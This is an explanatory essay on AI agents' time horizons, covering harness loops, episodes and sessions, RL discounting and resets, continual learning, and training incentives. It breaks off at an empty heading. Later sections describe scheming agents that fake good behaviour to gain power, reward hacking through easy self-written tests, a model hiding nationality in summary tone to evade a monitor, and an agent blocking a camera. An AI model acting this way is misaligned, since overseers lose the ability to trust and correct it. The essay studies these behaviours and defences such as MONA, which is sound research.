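# The operating time horizon of AI agents: telling short episodic agents from long-running and persistent ones

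## What does an AI agent's "time horizon" refer to?

The time horizon of an AI agent is, loosely, the span over which the agent works or plans ahead, but the term has no agreed precise meaning. Researchers use it for the number of steps in a task, the hours an agent runs, the time a person would need to do the same work, and several other quantities. The same agent can have a short time horizon by one of these measures and a long one by another.

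Some AI agents carry out one bounded task, after which the software around them discards everything they gathered. Others work for days, or start up repeatedly with notes from earlier occasions. Developers usually build the first kind, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works. A designer can check whether such an agent behaves safely by looking at one task at a time, because nothing from earlier tasks can affect the present one. If an agent keeps information, the designer also has to consider its past.

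### How an agent runs

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition settled on after collecting more than two hundred competing ones. A tool is any program the model can use, such as a web search or a command that lists the files in a folder.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles a prompt from the user's request and some standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message with no tool request and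 control goes back to the user.

The harness is the software that runs the loop, executes the tools, stores files and decides when to call the model. Researchers disagree about whether it is part of the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" only for the part that chooses the next action, which is the model and its prompting. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the harness as well. The definition matters when discussing memory, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it relies on the harness to store information and later put it back in the prompt.

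The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account in one call, counted in tokens (fragments of words). Each tool call lengthens the history, so a long task eventually fills the window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, which is called compaction, and continues the task.

A context reset is more drastic than compaction. It clears the window completely and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file. An Anthropic engineer's post on harness design reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of the window's limit. Context resets fixed this, but compaction did not. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely lacked this habit, so the engineer removed the resets. The number of context resets therefore depends on the model and the harness as well as on the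 work.

Three more terms describe stretches of an agent's activity. A run is one execution of an agent, from start to stop. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. A session is one continuous period of interaction, and the interface, not the task, determines when it starts and ends.

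Chen and colleagues stress that episodes and sessions do not correspond one to one. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and, once it has finished, to update the documentation, so that one session has two episodes. The next day the programmer asks for a database migration that takes until Friday, and closes the program every evening. If the harness saves the agent's progress each time, the migration is one episode spread over several sessions. A session in which the user only chats has no episodes. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the confusion about "long-term" memory to this mismatch, since some writers mean memory that outlasts the episode and others mean memory that outlasts the session.

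Even within one company, "session" can mean different things. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a session is a log of everything that has happened, rather than a single period of work. The log is stored outside the context window so that a new harness can pick up the work if the old one crashes. Session boundaries can also be invisible from outside. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's researchers could follow whole sessions in the company's own coding product, but they had no reliable way to group requests from other customers' software into sessions.

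A reset, as distinct from a context reset, removes what an agent gathered, so the next run starts without it. In the pattern that Ding and colleagues call episodic, the agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, returns an answer and resets. It loses its observations and any record of the sub-goals it gave up on. Many resets remove less. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that was meant to run for tens of hours. After a few hours it grew less active and often fell into idle loops, even with compaction, so the researchers reset its session every hour. Five minutes before each reset, the software prompted the agent to update its memory files, which survived the reset. The agent therefore started afresh each hour only in the sense that its conversation was cleared.

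### The quantities that share the name

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) defines the horizon as the length of the course of action an agent must sustain until it meets its goal, and allows that length to be measured in actions, tokens or elapsed time. These units convert into one another only if the agent acts at a steady pace.

Counting actions can overstate the length of a task, although it looks like the most natural measure, because a failing agent can keep acting without making progress. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded failure in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting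 for a reply. Of its 98 actions over 22 minutes, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. The paper therefore separates the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens rather than elapsed time as the unit for its experiments in automated research, which consumed up to a billion tokens. Zhang, Ji and colleagues object that elapsed time mixes the speed of the model with the speed of the tests and system overhead, and that it shrinks when agents work in parallel. Going from one worker agent to fifteen cut the elapsed time of their runs by a factor of about seven. Token counts avoid that problem and measure expense reliably, but they are a poor measure of how much got done. In one run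 of a rival system, the last improvement came at 231 million tokens, yet the agents went on to a billion, and 98% of the final 1,500 sessions contained no tool call.

Elapsed time can mean either time spent working or time on the calendar. Jin and colleagues distinguish "long-running" agents, which work without a break on a hard problem, from "long-lived" agents, which act now and then over days or months while the world changes around them. Their test environment replays several weeks of news and market data. Its clock moves forward only while the agent waits, because the model's computing time hardly matters next to weeks of waiting.

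Many people now use "time horizon" to mean an amount of human working time. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this a measure of difficulty. METR (2026) cautions that it is not how long an AI can work independently and that models that solve a task are usually much faster than people, so a model with a five-hour horizon may never have run for five hours.

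Another relevant interval is the time between human checks. An agent can run for a week with a person approving every step, or for an hour with nobody watching. Nijkamp and colleagues treat this interval as a separate quantity, alongside the size of the context window, the lifetime of the computer process and the typical time before some component fails. They argue that the size of the horizon, H, matters less than which of these limits it exceeds. A person can handle whatever goes wrong while the work fits between checks, but something in the harness has to do so once the work runs much longer. Anthropic measured a related interval in its coding product, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

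How long stored state lasts is independent of all the quantities above. A run that lasts a minute may write a summary that is still in use months later. Ding and colleagues describe a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher, and a saved credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to lapse.

Finally, a time horizon can mean how far into the future consequences still count when an agent makes a choice. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how language models represent time internally, uses this meaning, describing the horizon as the time scale over which a model or agent "expects its actions to matter". The study used horizons from one day to five hundred years and notes that people rarely state the horizon they have in mind, so a model must infer it. This kind of horizon has little to do with how long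 a system runs. An assistant may weigh effects thirty years away when it spends ten seconds answering a question about pensions. Software that has sorted messages for years may handle each one without considering any later effects.

### Long tasks, long contexts and long memories

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents and found that the literature routinely confuses three properties. They use "long-horizon" for a task that needs many successive decisions or actions, and "long-context" for a model that can take in many tokens in a single call. They treat "long-term memory" as a property of a whole system, meaning that information available at one step or session is still available at a later one.

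A long horizon, long context and memory can each occur without the others. An agent that converts the date format in ten thousand short files, one at a time, needs at least ten thousand actions. A model with a small context window can still do the task, because the harness can discard each file's history before opening the next. Long context occurs alone when a model reads an entire codebase in one call, answers one question about it, and starts from nothing on the next call. For memory alone, Chen and colleagues give the example of a system that saves a user's preferences and applies them in short, otherwise unrelated conversations.

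The definition of memory covers information that lasts between steps as well as between sessions, so a compaction summary that lets step 500 draw on step 3 already counts as long-term memory, and most agents on long tasks would have some. Chen and colleagues address this by separately distinguishing where the system carries the horizon. It may fit within one context, exceed the context but stay within one task, with the harness maintaining continuity, or persist across tasks. The failures differ at each level. Models make poor use of a crowded context window, harnesses lose information when they summarise or hand over, and stored knowledge goes stale or interferes with new work.

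None of the three properties is a length of time. A task that requires one action a day for a month has few steps but takes a long time. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) finds that engineers use "long-running" in at least three ways: for reasoning over many dependent steps, for a process that executes for hours or days, and for an agent whose identity and memory outlive any single task. The first and third correspond roughly to the long task and long memory of Chen and colleagues, while the second adds duration. Osmani also notes that production systems often combine all three, which helps explain why the terminology has stayed loose.

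### Five example systems

Five systems pull these quantities apart. The letters will serve as their names.

(a) A coding agent works for 20 hours on one task, and its operators then erase everything it gathered. This length is realistic, because *StateM* (2026), a paper on a harness for such agents, reports a 22-hour development run.

(b) A scheduler runs an agent for two minutes each morning. The agent reads the notes it left on earlier days, acts, adds to the notes and stops.

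(c) A chat assistant stores a user's preferences and applies them in every later conversation. If the assistant can also use tools, a stored preference may determine the details of an action even if nobody mentions that preference.

(d) A filter checks a stream of incoming messages day and night but retains nothing from one message to the next. Osmani describes agents that monitor such streams for content moderation or triage, though some of them do retain information between messages.

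(e) An agent works on one project for ten days, with dozens of context resets. Nijkamp and colleagues ran a project like this, in which an agent reproduced a published result in reinforcement learning while a person checked on it once a day. The agent woke 211 times and went through 47 context resets. Each time, it resumed from files.

| System | Elapsed time from start to stop | Rank | How long gathered information lasts | Rank |
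|---|---|---|---|---|
| (d) Message filter | Months | 1 | One message | 5 |
| (e) Ten-day project | Ten days | 2 | At least ten days | 3 |
| (a) Coding agent | 20 hours | 3 | 20 hours | 4 |
| (c) Chat assistant | Minutes per conversation | 4 | Until the user deletes it | 1–2 |
| (b) Morning agent | Two minutes per day | 5 | As long as the notes exist | 1–2 |

Of the five systems, the filter runs longest but keeps information for the shortest time, while the two with the shortest runs keep it longest. The morning agent works for about twelve hours in a year, less than the coding agent spends on a single task, yet its action on the last morning may depend on a note from the first. Ding and colleagues define "always-on" agents by retained state, so they would include an agent that runs once a day and keeps its state, but exclude one that runs continuously and resets between requests. A definition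 based on running time would include the second and exclude the first. The five systems were chosen to show that running time and memory can differ, and among agents in actual use, long running times and long memories may well usually go together.

System (e) is the hardest to place. The table counts its ten days as one stretch because the project is one task and therefore one episode. But each wake-up is also a separate run, and in the project of Nijkamp and colleagues the wake-ups came roughly an hour apart on average. Viewed as a series of runs, (e) resembles the morning agent on a faster schedule, with files linking each short run to the next. If its operators delete the files when the project ends, it keeps state between runs but not between tasks.

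## How does reinforcement learning separate episodic from continuing tasks?

Reinforcement learning researchers applied the word "episodic" to tasks long before language-model agents existed. At each step of a task, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. In an episodic task, the steps are divided into separate attempts, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. Each attempt ends in a terminal state, such as checkmate or the exit of the maze. The environment then resets to a starting position for the next attempt, regardless of how the last one ended.

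A continuing task, like keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature, has no such end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives two more examples, inventory management and portfolio management, where nobody can reset the environment to its starting state.

In reinforcement learning, a reset therefore acts on the environment. The agent keeps its policy, which is its rule for picking actions, and improves it from one episode to the next. Some agents also keep a working memory across episodes. When a language-model agent is reset, the harness instead clears what the agent gathered, but leaves the files it edited and the emails it sent as they are. The message filter from the earlier examples forgets each message before it reads the next, so it is episodic in this newer sense. Its task is still continuing, because a message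 it wrongly deletes stays deleted.

### Returns and the effective horizon

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a single quantity called the return. In an episodic task, the return can be the plain sum of rewards from now until the terminal state. In a continuing task, that sum may be infinite. If one agent earned a reward of 1 per step forever and another earned 2, both sums would be infinite, so comparing them would not show which agent did better.

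The usual remedy is discounting. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the return G becomes

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If every reward is 1, the discounted return is G = 1 + γ + γ² + … Multiplying by γ gives the same series without its leading 1, so γG = G − 1 and G = 1/(1 − γ). Discounting gives the whole infinite future as much total weight as an undiscounted sum gives the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. This number, the effective horizon, measures how far ahead the return reaches. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

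A discount factor of γ can also be interpreted as a chance of 1 − γ that the task stops after each step. The task would then last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and the expected undiscounted sum of its rewards would equal the discounted return.

A step has no fixed duration, so the effective horizon in clock time depends on how often the agent acts.

| γ | Effective horizon | Acting once a minute | Acting once a day |
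|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 minutes | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 16 hours 40 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 7 days | 27 years |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but their weights shrink fast. With γ at 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. For an agent that acts once a minute, a reward one day away counts for about half a millionth of an immediate reward when γ is 0.99, and for about 24% of one when γ is 0.999. Discounting does not limit how long the agent can run.

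A designer who raises γ to get a longer horizon may get worse performance. Wan and colleagues tested four standard learning algorithms on fifteen simulated robot tasks, and most results got worse when γ went from 0.99 to 0.999. On a task where a humanoid robot has to move forward, the algorithms' advantage over random behaviour shrank by between 42% and 75%. But two of the algorithms did far better at controlling a simulated swimmer with the higher γ.

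The trouble comes from how these algorithms estimate the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. Every state's value includes the same shared part, equal to the average reward divided by 1 − γ, which grows tenfold when γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999. Only the differences between state values help the agent choose an action, and errors in estimating a large shared part can obscure them. Wan and colleagues removed much of the shared part by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. This improved performance or left it about the same on all their tasks. Performance still declined as γ rose, though less steeply.

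### Average reward

For continuing tasks there is also a way to do without γ altogether. One can score a policy by the reward it earns per step in the long run:

r = the limit, as h grows, of (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₕ)/h, in expectation

A reward ten years away then counts as much as one now. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this formulation a natural fit for continuing tasks and long-running control systems.

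In a continuing task, ranking policies by their average discounted return gives the same order as ranking them by average reward. Suppose someone computes the discounted return at every step of an endless run and then averages those returns. Each reward counts at full weight in the return from its own step, at weight γ in the return from one step earlier, at weight γ² in the return from the step before that, and so on. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the average return is r/(1 − γ), where r is the average reward per step. Changing γ therefore multiplies every policy's score by the same factor. The choice of γ can still change which policy is best from a particular starting state, and it affects how well an algorithm learns.

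The long-run average reward ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times. A cleaning robot that breaks every vase in its first week and then works perfectly gets the same average as a robot that never broke one. The standard theory also assumes that early decisions have only temporary effects, which is false when an agent can do something irreversible.

### Rewriting an episodic task as a continuing one

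Any episodic task can be written as a continuing task by making its terminal state absorbing, which means the state leads only back to itself, with a reward of zero each time. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 then becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … Both versions have an undiscounted sum of 3 and a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ², so one set of equations covers both kinds of task.

Whether a task is episodic or continuing is partly the modeller's choice. For example, a cart may have to balance a pole that somebody sets upright again after each fall. A researcher can treat each attempt as an episode, with a reward of 1 for each step before the fall, or treat all the attempts as a single continuing task, with discounting and a penalty of 1 at each fall. In both versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

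Training a robot on an episodic or a continuing version of the same task can produce different behavior. Wan and colleagues trained the same simulated robots both ways. The episodic version counted only the rewards before the next reset, while the continuing version also counted later rewards and deducted 10 points for each reset. They then ran each trained policy for 10,000 steps. With an algorithm called soft actor-critic, the humanoid from the continuing version earned 8.0 points per step and needed 164 resets, while the one from the episodic version earned 6.2 and needed one or two. This is probably because a fall ended everything the episodic agent could earn, so it learned to be cautious, whereas the continuing agent could move aggressively and start again. Most other pairings of robot and algorithm showed the same pattern. In a follow-up, raising the reset penalty from 1 point to 100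 cut this humanoid's resets from 215 to 2, and it earned almost as much as before.

Adding the same constant to every reward also affects the two kinds of task differently. It doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but it can in an episodic one. If an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step, adding 2 points to each step's reward gives it a net gain of 1 point per step, so the best policy is to wander and never leave. This happens because the absorbing state's reward stays at zero while all the others go up.

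In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) treat an episode boundary as real if the agent or its learning process relies on the signal that an episode has ended, or if the reset restores an earlier state, allows repeated tries from it or erases the consequences of earlier actions. If a researcher merely cuts the log of one uninterrupted run into ten "episodes", nothing changes for the agent. This test seems right for language-model agents too, because it depends on what a reset removes rather than on what is labelled an episode.

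### Time limits

Many episodes end only because they reach a time limit. Researchers often want this because frequent restarts expose an agent to more varied situations. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) found that in small tasks random resets can speed up learning without changing the policy the agent finally reaches, whereas discounting does change it.

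Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of time limit. One is part of the task, as in a race to get as far as possible in one minute. The other is a convenience for training an agent whose real task has no end. If software treats the two the same way, the agent learns wrong value estimates.

The error comes from the way an agent updates its estimates. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. If the next state is a true terminal state, the second term is zero because no more reward will follow.

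Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it walks, with γ at 0.99 and no natural end to the walk. A steady stride is then worth 100 points. If a time limit ends the episode and the software records a terminal state, the update pulls the estimated value of that stride towards 1, while updates in the middle of an episode pull it towards 100. The estimate ends up in between, depending on how often the time limit is reached. Pardo and colleagues recommend keeping the discounted value of the next state in the update whenever only the time limit ended the episode, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

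In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop forward in training episodes of only 200 steps, then kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The length of training episodes therefore does not cap how long an agent can work. But I would not read too much into the ratio of 5,000 to 1, because hopping repeats one short cycle and the robot met nothing new after the first few seconds. Whether training can also give an agent goals that extend beyond the episode is a separate question.

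When the time limit is part of the task, the agent has to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show this with a game of two states. The agent can wait in state A for nothing, or jump to state B for 1 point. It can't leave B, and it loses 1 point for every further step there. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know the remaining time can't tell when that moment has come, so its best option is never to jump. Given the remaining time as an input, the hopping robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which is right for a race but bad for a robot that has to keep going.

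### Training with few resets

Resetting a simulation takes no effort, but with a physical robot, somebody usually has to put things back. A robot that practises closing a door needs a person to open it again after each success, unless it learns to open the door itself. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when such help is rare. Ordinary episodic training resets the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot means every few seconds or minutes. If a person intervened only every few hours or days, the resets would be 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps apart.

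The first experiment trained soft actor-critic with the gap between resets increased from 1,000 steps to 200,000. Performance dropped sharply on two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a fish that swims to a target. For the cheetah, the cause was the long chain of estimates that depend on one another, and breaking the chain every 1,000 steps largely fixed the problem. This did not help the fish, which must swim away from its target after reaching it before it can practise again, whereas the cheetah can keep improving its gait on an endless plain.

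Sharma and colleagues built EARL, a benchmark of six simulated tasks with resets only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. They scored agents on how well the final policy does the task from a normal starting position and on the average reward over all of training. Agents that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on the other.

Some methods designed for rare resets did well on the easier tasks. One, which alternates between doing the task and undoing it, learned to close a door perfectly. At inserting a peg into a hole, no such method scored above 0.02 out of 1, while an agent with frequent resets scored 1.00. Without resets, the agents drifted into parts of the environment where they learned little. Where they did succeed, this wandering made them more robust. When Sharma and colleagues started trained agents from unfamiliar positions on a task of moving a mug around a table, the scores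 of two agents trained with rare resets fell by 2% and 14%, compared with 37% for the agent trained with frequent resets.

Wan and colleagues later removed resets from five tasks and found a similar gap, but one case suggests that the reset itself is not always what matters. Their simulated swimmer kept turning until its front segment's angle reached about −50 radians, roughly eight full turns. The algorithm treated each new angle as a new state, although the swimmer's body was in a familiar position. Occasional random resets improved soft actor-critic's advantage over random behaviour about fifteenfold. Recording the angle within a single turn, with no resets, improved it about elevenfold, which suggests that the resets had helped largely by keeping the agent among states it had already encountered.

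A reset can also be partial. *CRONOS* (2026) examines robots whose models turn camera images and instructions into movements. Moving only the arm back to its starting pose, which needs no human help, raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points when the full scene was reset every 320 steps, and by 10 points when it was reset every 2,560. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent uses tools to reset the scene, sometimes directly to the start of the hardest part, such as the moment before a pin goes into its socket. Other work avoids restoring the scene. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes earlier systems that choose tasks so that one can start where another ends, and proposes a practice loop run by models that handle images and text.

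### Continual reinforcement learning

"Continuing" and "continual" mean different things in reinforcement learning. A continuing task has no episodes, while continual reinforcement learning concerns whether the agent can ever stop learning without performing worse. Controlling a building's temperature is a continuing task, but if the building always responds to its heating in the same way, the best controller may be a fixed rule. Conversely, Sharma and colleagues note that much of the research on continual learning uses ordinary episodes.

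*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best available agents are continual learners, meaning that they never stop learning in any history that could occur. The paper treats an agent as a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each possible action. The designer picks a set of simpler agents, called a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain one agent for every possible setting of its weights. Learning means switching between members of the basis as experience comes in, and an agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like one fixed member.

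Abel and colleagues give the example of an environment that contains ten different grid worlds. At each step there is a 0.1% chance that the environment switches to another grid world, and the agent cannot see which one is active. Any fixed policy performs poorly soon after a switch. They compared an agent with a constant learning rate to one whose learning rate shrinks to zero, and the agent that kept learning earned more reward.

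An obvious objection is that the same problem can count as continual with one basis and not with another, as Abel and colleagues themselves prove. They reply that any definition of learning probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that in practice the available hardware and the chosen network narrow the options. This reply is reasonable for a neural network in training, but harder to apply to a language-model agent with fixed parameters and a file of notes. If the basis consists of parameter settings, the agent stopped learning before anyone deployed it. If each member of the basis is the same model with a different fixed set of notes, an agent that keeps rewriting its notes may never stop learning.

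Meinert and colleagues define learning more broadly, counting changes to memory as long as new evidence can still affect later behaviour. They require that a continual learner is not told where one task ends and the next begins, that no reset erases the consequences of its actions, and that it keeps learning while it works. None of these conditions implies the others. For example, an agent can work for months in an environment that never resets without learning anything, or learn constantly in one that restarts every minute.

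## Over what period does training make an agent value consequences?

Some AI safety researchers classify agents more by how far ahead training rewards them for looking than by how long they run. They worry about an agent that behaves well now to gain power later, which it would do only if it valued something in the future. An agent that values only its score on today's task has no reason to give up part of that score for a chance to act next month, even if it stays in service for years.

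The difference also affects testing. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an agent that values only its reward in the current episode. Developers can expose this agent by putting it in an episode where it knows lying earns the most reward. A schemer, Carlsmith's term for an agent that performs well in training to gain power later, has a reason to hide what it would do.

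### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" to mean any natural-seeming unit of time, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivised episode is the period after an action within which training directly penalises the agent for ignoring consequences. Training cannot penalise the agent for ignoring a consequence that arrives too late to affect any update to its parameters. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode is therefore six months at most, and usually far shorter.

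Carlsmith shows how the intuitive and incentivised episodes can differ with a game in which an agent acts once a day and the developers call each day an episode. Each day, the agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, always taking earns 100 points in total, while always giving earns 990, because the last gift arrives too late to count. If training uses only the points from the day of each choice, it pushes the agent to take, since taking adds a point however many points arrived from the day before. If training uses the total over all 100 days, it pushes the agent to give. The intuitive episode is one day in both cases, but the incentivised episode is up to 100 days in the second.

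Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, but the usual training method also rewards internal computation at one token that helps to predict later ones. Training can therefore reward looking further ahead than the next token, even if each prediction is counted as a separate episode.

### Goals that extend beyond the episode

A beyond-episode goal concerns consequences that come after the incentivised episode ends. Training can produce such a goal even though it does not directly push an agent towards one. Suppose developers reward an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes may behave exactly like one that wants as many as possible over all time. If both earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which goal the agent learns.

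One argument for expecting the unlimited goal is that goals have no time limit by default. An agent that gets five minutes for a maths problem may learn to want the problem solved, whether or not the five minutes are up. It may also measure time differently from us. During training it might learn to finish within 100 clicks, and it is unclear how that limit would translate into days or weeks in the real world.

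However, an agent with a beyond-episode goal earns less reward whenever that goal distracts it from the task. If the agent spends its five minutes writing an appeal for somebody to solve the problem within the next century, training penalises it. Developers can create such conflicts on purpose by offering the coin collector fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith expects this to be less reliable once an agent understands that it is in training, because an agent with long-term goals might then refuse the offer to prevent training from changing those goals.

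Such an agent would also score well in training for the same reason, so training might favour a long-term goal. Carlsmith leaves open whether training could produce one this way. Training changes parameters in tiny steps, and each step from a short-term goal to a long-term one would have to improve the reward.

Developers may want the agent to have a long-term goal. If they reward it today for decisions they expect to raise profits in ten years, it may learn to pursue long-term profit. Carlsmith counts this as a beyond-episode goal because the reward depended on the developers' forecast and the profits themselves never affected training.

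### Experiments with a game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether training methods that should produce short-sighted agents really do. Their agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
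|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating on the current step but lowers its reward on the next step by a full point, whatever it did before. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that only the current reward should have counted, and expected a short-sighted agent to defect.

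Agents trained only with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely, almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent selection, the agents often cooperated. Each update used only the current step's reward, but selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

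To find out why, Krueger and colleagues replaced the selection step with a second layer of REINFORCE, which rewarded the total over several steps. Agents cooperated again, but only when this layer covered more than one step. Population-based training, by contrast, produced some cooperation even when selection followed every single step. They think selection favored cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is collecting the benefit.

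Another algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes led to cooperation without any second layer. It keeps an average of the rewards for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. An agent that tends to repeat its actions mostly receives two of the rewards in the table, 0 for continued cooperation and −0.5 for continued defection, so cooperating can come to seem as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This required a contrived start, in which the agent was set up as if it had once defected for a low reward and had cooperated just before its first step. Without that setup, every agent learned to defect.

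The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent benefits from its cooperation. This removed the problem in Q-learning and nearly removed it in population-based training, although groups of ten agents with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service, where recommending an article changed what readers liked and which readers stayed. There, population-based training predicted readers' clicks more accurately but also made their interests and the mix of readers change faster.

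These environments are tiny, and their designers made sure that influencing the future would lead to higher reward. They show that a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but they can't be used to estimate how often language model training has similar effects. Carlsmith suspects that an outer layer of selection often exerts much weaker pressure than the direct updates. But a company can easily add such a layer by accident, for example by training several agents and releasing the one with the best results after a month.

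### Keeping optimisation short on purpose

If long training horizons encourage plans that nobody can check, developers could shorten the horizons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this without making the agent useless at long tasks. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and doing so takes at least two actions.

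MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards in the return with an overseer's judgement:

credit for an action = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, and the overseer has to make it without seeing what the action leads to. The overseer can be a person, a model or a hand-written rule. An agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that look useful to the overseer. If its first action secretly sets up a cheat for the second, the first action gets no credit for the reward the cheat earns.

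Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not whether they covered difficult cases. Ordinary training taught the model to write very easy tests, so its measured score was high while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower measured score and better programs. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the model already programmed well, so the researchers had to prompt it to program badly at the start.

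In the second environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with doubt. The monitor almost never penalised this. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but left the MONA model's score unchanged. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

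The third environment, a small grid world, allowed longer plans. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both boxes and score twice. With a training horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended, while longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. But when the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. The best horizon therefore depended on how well the overseer could judge the agent's actions.

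The main drawback of MONA is that an agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Since MONA does not maximise total reward, it almost inevitably gets less of it, and in the programming task this helped only because the reward was flawed. The researchers do not recommend the method for today's systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward are enough. They developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

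The protection also disappears if the approval depends on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the fixed copy responded to it. MONA also does not stop one-step cheats, such as a program that stores the expected test answers.

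A MONA agent may take thousands of actions in one run, but its incentivised episode is a single step, so its running time does not show how far ahead training rewards it for looking. The agent may still have long-term goals, because the overseer's approval may teach it to value later results or because it may have acquired such goals before this stage of training. MONA only removes one incentive to pursue those goals through plans that the overseer does not understand.

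### Training across attempts and context resets

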